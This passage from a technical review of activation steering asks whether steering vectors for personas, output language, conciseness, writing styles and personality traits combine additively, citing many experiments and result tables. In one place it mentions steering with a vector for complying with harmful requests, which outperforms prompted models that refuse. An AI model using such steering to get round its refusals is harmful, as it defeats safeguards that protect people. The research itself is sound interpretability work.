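The sum closes only 7 percent of the gap. The real activation, which includes any interaction between persona and task, closes only 13 percent, so addition does not cause most of the failure. No single activation at this token and layer can replace several lines of persona description. With the persona text in place, substituting the sum at the same layer gave a median KL of only 0.229 across all 48 pairs.

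Attention explains why the text matters so much. At every layer, a model stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value. Attention compares each new token with the stored keys and brings in the matching values. When the persona description is in the prompt, every word of the answer can draw on the vectors stored for all of it, whereas without the description, later words can get the persona only from the vectors stored for one altered token and from the answer so far. Additivity at one token therefore doesn't imply that a single addition will sustain a behavior throughout an answer.

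Other experiments that directly edit the stored keys and values also support this account. In a small experiment, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) had Qwen 3 32B process a conversation with a persona called Aura, then changed the stored vectors for the model's own past words by about 15 percent along a persona direction. This shifted the persona in the model's next response, even though the text of the conversation was the same.

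Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, prompted Llama-3.1-8B to be a terse nurse, but replaced its stored keys and values with those from a run in which it played an anxious coding-bootcamp graduate. When they replaced layers 9 to 20, the answers contained 15.5 of the graduate's typical expressions per 100 words. Replacing layers 1 to 8 gave almost none, and replacing layers 21 to 31 gave 10.5 but made the text very repetitive. An equal mixture of the two personas' vectors at layers 9 to 20 gave only 3.2, so the effect wasn't proportional to the graduate's share of the mixture. The study covers one pair of personas and one question, with ten answers per condition. The substituted vectors also came from words the model had written as the graduate, which may account for part of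 the effect.

### Effects that differ from token to token

Steering at one token can still be enough to change some behaviors. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered four models with up to 32 billion parameters, starting at the last prompt token and stopping after one or five tokens. They tested refusal, sentiment, politeness and the format of the final answer to math problems. This brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to general ability. It even influenced the format of answers that came after long reasoning.

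This result doesn't contradict Xu's, because the tests differ. If a refusal begins with "Sorry", the model can continue from that text, whereas an engineer's outlook has to shape many separate choices. Zhu and Zhu tuned the strength for each behavior, while Xu added the persona's effect at its natural size. Zhu and Zhu also scored whether the behavior appeared, which is easier to achieve than matching the probabilities of particular words under a full persona prompt.

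The length of the persona description probably matters too. Zhu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can give an attention head exactly the same output as adding a token to the prompt. But the proof assumes a fixed activation for the token attending to the prompt. As that activation changes, the outputs become harder to match, especially when the added prompt is longer. Consistent with this, errors measured in OLMo 3 7B tended to grow with the number of added tokens.

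The effect of a prompt also varies from token to token within an answer, whereas a standard steering vector adds the same amount at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took answers a model had written when instructed to show a trait, and computed the activations for the same words with and without the instruction. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. For sycophancy, it was larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn either flattering or neutral.

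They then trained vectors to imitate these differences, with a strength that depends on the activation at each token. The table shows average scores in Llama-3.1-8B for three traits (evil, sycophancy and making things up), with each method's strength set so that its text was as coherent as the prompted text:

| Method | Trait score |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 30.2 |
| Trained vector, one layer, constant strength | 50.1 |
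| Trained vector, one layer, strength varies by token | 74.7 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, constant strength | 91.3 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, strength varies by token | 96.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 95.7 |

Vectors can replace an instruction for a single trait if they act on many tokens and layers. Varying the strength by token helps a lot when the vectors act on one layer, but only a little when they act on all layers.

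A persona and a task may well have their strongest effects at different tokens. A sum of two constant vectors would then push toward both behaviors at every token, including many where a prompt would push toward only one or neither. A test at one token can't detect this problem.

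## Output language plus a second behavior: a sum that partly works

Output language and length are a good pair for testing whether two vectors can be combined, because a program can measure both and an answer can be short in any language. Kang and colleagues tested this pair in four chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

The conciseness vectors come from prompts with and without an instruction such as "Be concise". Each of the nine language vectors is the average activation over 260 examples in the target language minus the average over 260 English examples, all from a translation dataset. A language vector therefore reflects which language the model has just read. Adding it to an English prompt makes the model answer in the target language, presumably because chat models normally reply in the language of the prompt.

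Kang and colleagues first tested every vector alone, at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best at early layers and failed almost completely at the latest one, while conciseness steering worked best nearer the middle. They then used these settings for the pair:

| Model | Language: layer, strength | Conciseness: layer, strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6, 4 | 14, 6 |
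| Llama-3.1-70B | 16, 4 | 36, 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10, 40 | 22, 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12, 80 | 28, 80 |

The vectors' strengths were not retuned for the pair, which makes the test stricter because a strength that suits one vector alone may be too high when a second is added.

### Scoring both behaviors at once

Each combination gets three scores from 0 to 1. The language score is the share of answers that a classifier confidently assigns to the target language, and the conciseness score is the fraction of the original length that steering removes. The third score, assigned by another model, Qwen3-8B, measures relevance and coherence, since a very short, meaningless answer in German could otherwise score well on both other measures.

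Kang and colleagues combine the scores with a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{R}}$$

where $L$, $C$ and $R$ are the scores for language, conciseness and relevance. Suppose the language vector overwhelms the conciseness vector, so that the scores are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95. Their ordinary average is 0.65, the same as if all three scores were 0.65. The harmonic mean is only 0.14, compared with 0.65 for the balanced case. It is zero whenever one score is zero, and it can never exceed three times the lowest score. This suits a test of joint behavior because success on one behavior can't make up for failure on the other.

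However, Kang and colleagues average each score over all the answers before combining the scores. For example, if half of the answers are in German at full length, the other half are in English but 80 percent shorter, and all are relevant, the scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 1. Their harmonic mean is 0.55, although no single answer shows both behaviors. Computing the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging would catch this.

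A high harmonic mean also isn't evidence of additivity, since each vector could lose some of its effect and still leave a good score.

### Short answers in another language

The two behaviors can appear together. Asked how vaccinations protect individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is, Llama-3.1-8B with both vectors answered, "Vakzine schützt vor Infektionen: - Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit, keine Schmerzen" (roughly, "Vaccines protect against infections: no infection: no illness, no pain"). Kang and colleagues list it as a success. The answer is short and in German, but it contains grammatical errors and leaves out herd immunity.

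As a baseline, they added an instruction for the language and one for brevity to the same questions, using the best of three wordings for each. Steering's average score was generally below this baseline, and its scores varied widely between languages in all four models. Llama-3.1-8B did worst, and Qwen2.5-14B did best, with high scores in most languages.

Prompting is a useful baseline because most people would try it first and because it shows that the model can write short answers in the target language, so the shortfall must come from the steering. But comparing steering with prompting doesn't show whether the two vectors interfere, because one of them might be weak on its own. Kang and colleagues don't compute an interaction term.

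Steering did beat prompting on average in every model when the combination included a vector for complying with harmful requests. This was true both when that vector was combined with the language vector alone and when all three vectors were combined. However, models often refuse harmful requests when prompted, which keeps the prompting baseline low.

Some of the variation between languages may come from the scoring, because the conciseness score counts tokens and some languages need more tokens than others for the same content. Suppose the original English answer has 300 tokens and a short English version has 60, for a score of 0.8. If the target language needs twice as many tokens, the same short answer has 120 and scores 0.6. The language vector would then lower the conciseness score even if it left the conciseness vector's effect intact. Kang and colleagues also mention tokenization as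 a possible cause. Using answers steered only toward the target language as the baseline, instead of the original English answers, would remove the problem.

### Injection at separate layers

In Llama-3.1-8B, the language vector enters at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14. If $a$ is the language vector, $b$ the conciseness vector and $F$ the computation between those layers, the activation at layer 14 becomes

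$$F(h + a) + b$$

Adding both vectors at layer 14 would instead give $F(h) + a + b$. Eight layers have already responded to the language vector and changed the activation in other ways before the conciseness vector is added, so the two interventions can't interact in those layers, though they still can in all the later ones.

Applying the language and conciseness vectors at different layers is a sensible way to steer, since each vector acts where it works best. But it tests whether the two interventions can coexist, not whether the vectors add at one layer. Kang and colleagues don't report a single-layer sum of these two vectors, so it is unclear how much separating them helped. Their only sum at one layer is in the combination of all three vectors, two of which share a layer.

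Two earlier successes also applied the vectors at separate layers. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, chose this method because a previous study had mostly failed to merge several vectors into one. They steered Phi-3 toward two instructions at once, pairing an output format with a length limit in one case and lowercase text with avoiding a given word in the other.

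For most of these instructions, they didn't use a fixed strength. If $u$ is the vector scaled to length 1 and $\bar{z}$ is the average of $h \cdot u$ on prompts that contain the instruction, the strength for a new activation is

$$\alpha = \bar{z} - h \cdot u$$

This is the same operation as affine concept editing with a strength of 1, so it doesn't push an activation too far when that activation already contains the behavior.

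To make the model avoid a word, Stolfo and colleagues subtracted a vector for including it, because the vector for "do not use this word" raised the word's logit. For their second pair, they therefore added one vector and subtracted the other.

In both pairs, steering improved adherence to both instructions. Format vectors used alone raised accuracy from about 10 to about 30 percent when the prompt didn't mention the format. The conciseness vector at a strength of 20 shortened one movie plot from 324 words to 81. The result for pairs is encouraging but limited to one model. Stolfo and colleagues expect problems when instructions conflict.

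*Multi-property steering of large language models with dynamic activation composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) is the other early success. Kang and colleagues report that it combined language, safety and formality in a single model by adding vectors at every attention head in all layers, which is even further from a sum at one point. Kang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2024) that added two vectors at one layer, for behaviors related to wealth and power, with partial success.

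### The case for perpendicular vectors

Kang and colleagues conjecture that two vectors compose well when they are nearly perpendicular. They found cosines close to zero between the vectors for language, conciseness and compliance, except for a slight positive cosine between language and conciseness at late layers. That was also the pair that fell below the prompt baseline.

The evidence for this is thin. It consists of cosines for three pairs of vectors, and only two of those pairs were tested separately. Those two pairs also differ in baseline difficulty, questions and scoring, any of which could explain why one did better than the other.

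The cosine also comes from the wrong layers. The overlap between language and conciseness appears at late layers, where neither vector is added to the model. Nobody measured the relevant angle, which is the one at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B between the conciseness vector and the change the language vector has caused by then.

Even the sign is puzzling, because a slight positive overlap shouldn't hurt in a linear model. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of $c$, their sum has a component of $1 + c$ along each of them. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore strengthen both pushes by 10 percent, while a cosine of −0.5 would halve them. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models with Internal Activations* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proves a similar theorem for personality traits. If the cosine is zero or positive, a suitable strength for the second vector lets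 the model express both traits, and a positive cosine lowers the strength required. If the cosine is negative, no strength works for both. But the theorem assumes that each trait's score is approximately linear in the activation, so it can't show that real models behave this way.

Tokenization could also explain the relationship between the cosine and the conciseness score, even if overlap between the vectors had no effect on the output. Kang and colleagues found that the cosine between the language and conciseness vectors was higher for languages that need more tokens. Those languages could also get lower conciseness scores simply because their answers contain more tokens.

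In an appendix, Kang and colleagues examine the relationship separately for each language. The cosines tended to be further from zero where adding a second vector substantially lowered the score compared with language steering alone. For example, adding the compliance vector in Qwen2.5-32B lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages with the highest late-layer cosines for that pair. They call this preliminary support and say that the relationship is "not perfect".

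This comparison has its own problem, because the score for language alone combines two measures while the score for a pair combines three. If language and relevance both score 0.9, their harmonic mean is 0.9. Adding a conciseness score of 0.6 lowers it to 0.77, even if the second vector has done no harm. The answers also had different length limits, 64 tokens for language alone and 512 when conciseness was involved.

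A better test would use many pairs of vectors with a wide range of cosines, add both vectors in each pair at the same layer, and compare the strength of each behavior with its strength when its vector is added alone. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space often have small cosines, so a small cosine may not be enough to keep two effects separate.

### Personality vectors added at one layer

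Feng and colleagues added vectors at the same layer, and for one pair they measured everything needed to calculate an interaction term. They steered Qwen2.5-7B with the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous", separately and together, each at a strength of 1. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for both traits and for carelessness. The last row is calculated from their averages.

| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
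|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Interaction term | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The sum produces both traits at almost the same level as each vector does alone. This is the clearest success among these experiments, because the experiment adds both vectors at one layer and also tests each one separately. The scores also seem reasonable, since GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of 200 answers had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of human experts.

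This is still only one pair, and an easy one, because the inventive vector hardly affects nervousness and the nervous vector hardly affects inventiveness. The table therefore mainly shows that neither vector disturbs the other's effect. Carelessness is the only trait that both vectors raise, and the inventive vector raises it by just 0.7 points.

A second experiment looks less additive on closer inspection. Feng and colleagues held the "outgoing" vector at a strength of 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector. The outgoing score stayed between 84.2 and 86.1, which they take as evidence that the traits are independent. But their earlier test of the compassionate vector alone allows another comparison:

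| Strength of compassionate vector | Compassion score, vector alone | Compassion score, with outgoing vector |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| +1 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| +2 | 97.1 | 98.4 |

At positive strengths, the outgoing vector makes almost no difference. At a strength of −1, subtracting compassion lowers the score by 19.0 points on its own but by only 5.7 when the outgoing vector is present, so the interaction term is 13.3 points. If we treat the scores as probabilities and convert them to log-odds, the two drops are 1.35 and 0.56, so the ceiling of the scale doesn't explain the gap. The numbers come from separate experiments that may have differed, though the close agreement at the other strengths suggests similar setups. Two vectors may therefore combine well when both are added but poorly when one is subtracted.

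Some of the vectors overlap considerably, although Feng and colleagues call them approximately orthogonal. The cosine is 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless". The side effects can be smaller than one would expect from these cosines. At a strength of 2, the nervous vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by only 15.4. It isn't clear what adding two overlapping vectors would do, because the pair in the first table was chosen for its small overlap.

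They also built a system that predicts a strength from −2 to 2 for each of five personality dimensions before every reply, then adds the weighted sum of their vectors at one layer. Across six models, a judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73 to 91 percent of comparisons. This is weak evidence about addition, since steering with a single well-chosen vector might do as well. A model whose prompt described the predicted traits would have been a fairer baseline than an unsteered one.

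### Vectors derived from changes to the weights

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) started from the view that existing steering vectors combine unreliably, whereas changes to a model's weights combine well. They therefore tried to turn weight changes into steering vectors.

They trained a small weight change, called a LoRA adapter, for each of three styles: long analogies, bullet points, and pompous, archaic language. Adding the adapters with strengths $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ changes the activation at a given layer. For small strengths, the new activation is approximately

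$$h(s) \approx h(0) + \sum_k s_k \frac{\partial h}{\partial s_k}$$

Each derivative, averaged over many prompts, is a steering vector for one style. The approximation leaves out squares such as $s_1^2$ and products such as $s_1 s_2$, and Kunda and colleagues prove that the second derivatives limit the size of the resulting error. They also developed a version that adds a trained correction vector for each pair of styles and another for all three together, so it is no longer a plain sum of three vectors.

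They generated 100 answers for each of the eight ways to switch the three styles on or off. Classifiers then checked whether each requested style was present. The table gives the average percentage for the three styles:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-4-E2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 24.5 | 31.6 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Linear-AcT, the best earlier method | 25.4 | 34.3 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
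| New vectors, plain sum | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| New vectors with corrections | 64.7 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 46.4 |
| Adapters added to the weights | 89.4 | 76.7 | 68.5 | 78.2 |

The new vectors have a large advantage in Qwen and almost none in Gemma. In all three models, converting the adapters to vectors loses much of their effect. The adapters act at every layer while the vectors act at one, but steering at every layer with the plain sum helped substantially only in Qwen, where the average rose to 76.4 percent. In Mistral, the average fell to 32.6 percent.

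These percentages cover both single styles and combinations. Each style is on in four of the eight conditions: alone, in two pairs, and in the triple. A vector that always worked alone and never in combination would therefore score 25 percent, close to the 27.4 percent average for difference-of-means vectors.

The plain sum did better than that in Qwen, scoring 67.0 percent for bullet points, 56.2 percent for archaic language and 43.0 percent for analogies. Even if each style had always appeared when requested alone, it must have appeared in at least 56, 42 and 24 percent of the answers that combined it with others. So the styles partly survive addition, though these figures don't measure how often one answer contained all the requested styles. Some of the bullet points probably would have appeared without steering, because even the weakest method scored 21.5 percent on them.

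The comparison may also be unfair to the older methods. Kunda and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original publications, but the strength that works best differs greatly between models. One difference-of-means answer from Mistral began "In the quambleence to Indubmandyly", which suggests that the strength was too high. The classifiers check only for style, so text like this could count as a success.

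## Sums that produce neither behavior

Adding the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous" kept both traits almost intact in Qwen2.5-7B. In other experiments, researchers combined vectors that worked alone, and the model showed few of the behaviors or stopped writing sensible text. A sum can fail in at least four ways, which look different in the output:

| What goes wrong | How it shows in the output | A test for it |
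|---|---|---|
| The vectors cancel | Fluent text, with the behaviors near their normal levels or even reversed | Measure how each vector alone affects the other behavior |
| Averaging leaves each vector too weak | Fluent text with a faint trace of each behavior | Multiply the average by the number of vectors |
| The total push is too large | Repetition, invalid answers, or the same answer to every question | Add a single vector of the same total length |
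| One behavior drowns the other | Fluent text that clearly shows only one behavior | Lower the strength of the dominant vector |

### Five behaviors in one vector

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) describes an early attempt to combine five behaviors in one vector. Stolfo and colleagues later steered at separate layers because of its poor results. The behaviors were agreeableness, opposition to immigration, wealth seeking, political sycophancy, and myopia (preferring rewards now over larger rewards later). Each behavior had about 1,000 two-choice questions, and the score was the share of answers that matched the behavior.

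Van der Weij and colleagues first steered Llama 2 7B Chat with each vector alone. Four of the five vectors worked in both directions, but the sycophancy vector did almost nothing. They then combined all five vectors as a sum or a mean, using either a strength of 1 for every vector or the strengths that had worked best alone. They added and subtracted each combination, for a total of eight tests.

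The four recipes contain very different amounts of each vector. Here are the strengths for addition at layer 15, calculated from the best single strengths:

| Behavior | Best strength alone | Mean, equal strengths | Mean, tuned strengths | Sum, equal strengths | Sum, tuned strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opposition to immigration | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
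| Myopia | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Wealth seeking | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |

Every recipe except the sum with tuned strengths produced clearly smaller effects than single vectors did. This is expected for the two means even if effects add perfectly, because each vector had only 10 to 40 percent of its best strength.

No combination kept a substantial effect on wealth seeking, even though both sums contain its vector at the full strength of 1, so dilution can't explain the loss. The other four vectors must have removed the effect, either by shifting the model's answers the other way or by disrupting them in general. A few combinations did disrupt them in general, making the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

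Adding the combined vector tended to lower opposition to immigration and subtracting it tended to raise it, the reverse of the intended effect. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. With tuned strengths, adding the combined vector raised myopia more than the myopia vector did alone, but subtracting it also raised myopia above its normal level.

Van der Weij and colleagues suspect that merging the vectors changes their direction too much. That is plausible, but they don't report the angles between the vectors or how each vector alone affects the other four behaviors, so cancellation is an assumption. The reversal could happen even if the effects were additive, because the other vectors' side effects could outweigh the immigration vector's own effect.

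They also added each of the five vectors at a different layer, from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth seeking then responded about as strongly as they had to single vectors, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded more weakly and less reliably. This is weaker evidence for using separate layers than it looks, because they tested 81 overall strengths for the separate vectors, from −2 to 2, but only the few fixed recipes for the combined one.

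### Weaker traits with each added vector

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) measured the loss more directly for writing styles in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 36 styles, most of them from PLUME, a benchmark of writing preferences. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that produced the style most strongly while keeping the text's average coherence at or above 75 out of 100. GPT-4.1-mini scored both style and coherence.

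They then steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two vectors at a time, combined in one of four ways:

- Perpendicular sum: remove the second vector's component along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
- Separate layers: add each vector at its own tuned layer, or one layer apart if the two layers are the same.
- Tuned mean: average the two vectors at their tuned strengths.
- Equal-length mean: scale both vectors to length 1, average them, and multiply by a fixed strength.

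The perpendicular sum and the tuned mean apply only when both vectors have the same best layer. Otherwise, both are identical to the separate-layers method, so the first three rows of the results below share some runs. The loss is how far the average trait score falls below the scores of the same vectors used alone.

| Method | Qwen: trait score | Qwen: loss | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait score | Llama: loss | Llama: coherence |
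|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular sum | 46.8 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Equal-length mean, layer 16 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Equal-length mean, layer 20 | 56.4 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method loses at least 15 points compared with using the same vectors alone, so the loss can't come simply from including styles that steer badly. Only the equal-length mean keeps the text coherent.

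In Llama, style trades off against coherence, since the three methods that produce incoherent text also have the highest trait scores. In Qwen, the equal-length mean at layer 20 beats all three on both style and coherence. The other methods seem to steer Qwen so strongly that they damage its style as well as its coherence.

Adding the behavior vectors at separate layers worked badly here, although it had looked promising in Llama 2. The earlier test required only a one-letter or yes-or-no answer, but here the model had to write a coherent response, which gives errors more chances to build up.

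Subbiah and colleagues then combined up to four vectors and had the models write summaries and emails. One set of four represented preferences for a step-by-step structure, a simile, ampersands instead of "and", and the style of a children's book. GPT-4o rated how well the text matched the preferences, from −2 to 2. Ratings fell for every method as the number of vectors grew, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or below. Text from the equal-length mean stayed much more coherent than text from the other methods, which became incoherent.

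Some of this decline is built into the equal-length mean. With $n$ vectors, it changes the activation to

$$h + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{v_j}{\|v_j\|}$$

Because the vectors are averaged and the strength $\alpha$ stays fixed, each vector gets weaker as more are added. In Qwen at layer 20, $\alpha$ is 58, which gives each vector a length of 29 in a pair and 14.5 in a set of four. The combined vector also shrinks, from a length of about 41 for a pair to 29 for a set of four, if the vectors are perpendicular. This fits the finding that coherence rose as vectors were added. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ should grow with the number of vectors, but nobody has measured how much of the lost style a larger $\alpha$ would restore.

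Many single vectors also lost much of their effect on the summaries and emails, which were harder than the short questions used for tuning. Combining the vectors therefore does not fully explain the low scores with four vectors.

### Text that falls apart

The most complete failure is a plain sum that Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) used as a baseline in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. They tested requirements that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, in lowercase, or in 10 to 50 words. They made a difference-of-means vector for each requirement, multiplied each by 3.0, and added them together at layer 10 of Qwen3-8B. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement.

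The study's main method trains special input tokens, and the researchers held some behaviors out of that training. The results below are also split into trained and held-out behaviors, although the researchers built the sum the same way for both.

| Method | Two behaviors | Two, at least one held out | Three behaviors | Three, at least one held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
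| Merged weight changes | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |

Another model rated the quality of the correct answers from 1 to 5. Those from the sum averaged 1.1, compared with 4.9 for those from instructions. So the sum's rare successes were mostly broken text that met the requirements by chance, which could easily happen with a requirement such as lowercase.

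Broken text suggests that the steering was too strong, but the study doesn't show that adding the vectors together caused it. Radevski and colleagues report no scores for single vectors, but note that these did much worse than instructions in earlier work. If each vector alone succeeded on only about 13 percent of questions, and the successes were independent, both would succeed on about 1.6 percent. The researchers did not test the sum on four behaviors, so there is no result for larger sums.

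Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, tried to find the cause of this kind of collapse. Deng computed vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism, each from one pair of prompts, then added all three to the attention output at 12 consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-4B and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 15 without steering to 22 at a strength of 0.05, 100 at 0.1, and 9,091 at 0.2. In one example, the steered model wrote of "the exquisite, self-moralizing certainties of self-vulnerability".

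Deng then measured the residual stream's length and the cosine between the final activation and each steering direction, at a strength of 0.5, where perplexity was above 120,000. The residual stream reached 3.4 times its normal length at layer 18. The cosine was 0.64 to 0.66 with one vector at a time and fell to 0.38 to 0.43 with all three. Deng concludes that collapse has two independent causes: activations grow too long, and overlapping directions weaken each other. The overlap was large, with cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 between the vectors.

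To separate the causes, Deng built a version that keeps the length of the attention output fixed and makes the vectors perpendicular, then removed these constraints. The test used 50 grade-school math problems unrelated to the three vectors.

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| No steering | 92% |
| Three vectors, length fixed, made perpendicular | 98% |
| Three vectors, length fixed, still overlapping | 92% |
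| Three vectors, no constraints | 4% |
| Length fixed and made perpendicular, but applied to the whole layer output | 4% |

The differences between 92 and 98 percent amount to only three problems, so they mean little. The drop to 4 percent is clear, but overlap alone doesn't cause it, because overlapping vectors did no harm when the length was fixed.

The evidence that length is the cause is weaker. In the last row, the text collapsed even though the length stayed fixed. Deng attributes this to damage to the facts stored in the MLP blocks. A simpler explanation is that this version rotates the whole residual stream by up to about 9 degrees at each layer, instead of rotating only the much smaller attention output. A large enough change in direction may be enough to break the text. The experiments also lack two controls, perpendicular vectors with no limit on length and a single vector as long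 as the sum of three. Without the second, we can't tell whether the text breaks because several directions are combined or because the added vector is too long.

Overlap also doesn't explain the drop in the cosines very well. Vectors this similar mostly reinforce each other, and the sum of three would have a cosine of 0.91 to 0.95 with each of them. Simple addition therefore predicts a much smaller drop than the 34 to 43 percent that Deng measured. The measured drop may just reflect how badly the model was already disrupted. Overlap does make the sum longer, about 2.8 times the length of one vector instead of the 1.7 times expected if the three were perpendicular, so length and overlap are not really independent in this experiment. Deng establishes that limiting the push prevents collapse, but the claim that overlap weakens each direction remains mostly an assumption.

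### One behavior outweighs the other

Subbiah and colleagues report that one trait often dominated the other, especially with the equal-length mean. This makes sense, because vectors of equal length can have unequal effects. In Llama 2, for example, the best strength for a single trait ranged from 0.5 for agreeableness to 2 for myopia.

But their averages can't confirm this, because the two average scores will be the same if the first trait dominates in half of the pairs and the second in the other half. The largest gap between the averages was in Llama with the tuned mean (61.9 and 42.8), not with the equal-length mean. Comparing each trait's score in each pair with its score under its own vector alone would show how often one of the traits disappears.

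In a milder example, *BILLY* (2025) merged the vectors for a creative persona and an environmentalist persona, and the judges gave the answers more credit for creativity. The answers still had an environmentalist structure, with creative language as decoration. But the judges had to divide 100 points among the personas, so a higher score for creativity could have lowered the environmentalist score even if the environmentalist vector kept its full effect.

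Deng also found that one direction dominated the others when the vectors overlapped, although the text stayed grammatical. This result is hard to interpret for two reasons. The first vector, empathy, was meant to have the largest effect, with a strength of 0.12 compared with 0.08 and 0.04 for the other two. The measurement also attributes to the first vector everything it shares with the others. Because the vectors are so similar, a large score for the first could reflect their common content rather than empathy suppressing accountability and minimalism.

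Researchers have therefore seen one behavior outweigh another, but they haven't separated real interference from unequal strengths.

### Could better settings rescue the sums?

One can reply to all these results that the researchers simply chose bad layers and strengths. The reply has some force, because they searched for good settings mostly with one vector at a time:

| Study | Search with single vectors | Search with the combination |
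|---|---|---|
| Van der Weij and colleagues | 14 strengths at 8 layers | Four recipes, added and subtracted, at 2 layers |
| Subbiah and colleagues | 2 layers, strengths up to 5.5 | Four methods, with no search over strengths |
| Radevski and colleagues | Small validation set, then one layer and strength for all behaviors | None |
| Deng | None | Nine strengths, judged only by perplexity |

None of the four tuned the strengths for a particular pair, although strengths tuned for single vectors may be too high when two are combined. This objection applies most strongly to the steering-token baseline, which used the same layer and multiplier for every behavior, from Spanish to word counts. Kang and colleagues found that language and conciseness vectors worked best at different layers, so one layer was unlikely to suit both.

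Deng's sweep has a similar gap, because Deng didn't check whether the three behaviors appeared at the lowest strength. Perplexity rose by only 47 percent at that strength, so the text may still have been readable.

A sum may also fail because one of its vectors never worked well on its own. In the PLUME experiments, some styles, such as rhyme and screenplay format, remained weak or made the text incoherent even after tuning. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested vectors from seven types of prompts. All seven had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. If two vectors each fail independently on a third of questions, both will work on only 44 percent, even if they don't interfere with each other.

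Poor settings don't explain every failure. In Llama 2, the wealth-seeking vector lost its effect when combined with other vectors, even at the strength and layer that worked for it alone. A different strength might have restored the effect, but then the best strength would depend on which other vectors are present. That dependence would itself be a failure of simple addition or a side effect of the other vectors.

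In the PLUME results, Llama's equal-length mean at layer 20 had a coherence of 87.6, well above the threshold of 75, so a larger $\alpha$ would probably recover some of the lost style. In Qwen at the same layer, coherence was already down to 75.9 and the traits were still 20 points below their single-vector scores, so a larger $\alpha$ would probably make the text incoherent before it closed the gap. Changing the balance between the two vectors or moving them to another layer might still help. At layer 16, Qwen had a coherence of 97.0, which leaves plenty of room for a larger $\alpha$.

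A fair test would try a grid of strengths for each pair of vectors, choose the best combination on one set of prompts, and report its result on another. Five strengths per vector give 25 combinations for a pair and 625 for a set of four, before varying the layer. Subbiah and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason they did not tune fully.

If a search found settings at which the sum of two vectors produced both behaviors, it would show that the behaviors can coexist. But having to search for each combination would remove much of the appeal of adding vectors, which is that one can build each vector once and combine it freely. With 36 vectors there are 630 pairs and 58,905 sets of four, far too many to tune separately.

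## Which directions can be summed: overlap and superposition

A sum of steering vectors can fail because the vectors cancel. If two vectors $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, their sum has a component of $1 + c$ along each. At $c = 0.5$ this component is 1.5, so the sum pushes both behaviors more strongly than intended. At $c = -0.9$ it is only 0.1, and neither behavior is likely to appear.

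Real steering vectors cover much of this range. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports the cosines between vectors for the Big Five, the five traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. The last two columns are calculated from these cosines, with every vector scaled to length 1.

| Pair | Cosine | Component of the sum along each vector | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
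| Openness and extraversion | 0.682 | 1.68 | 1.83 |
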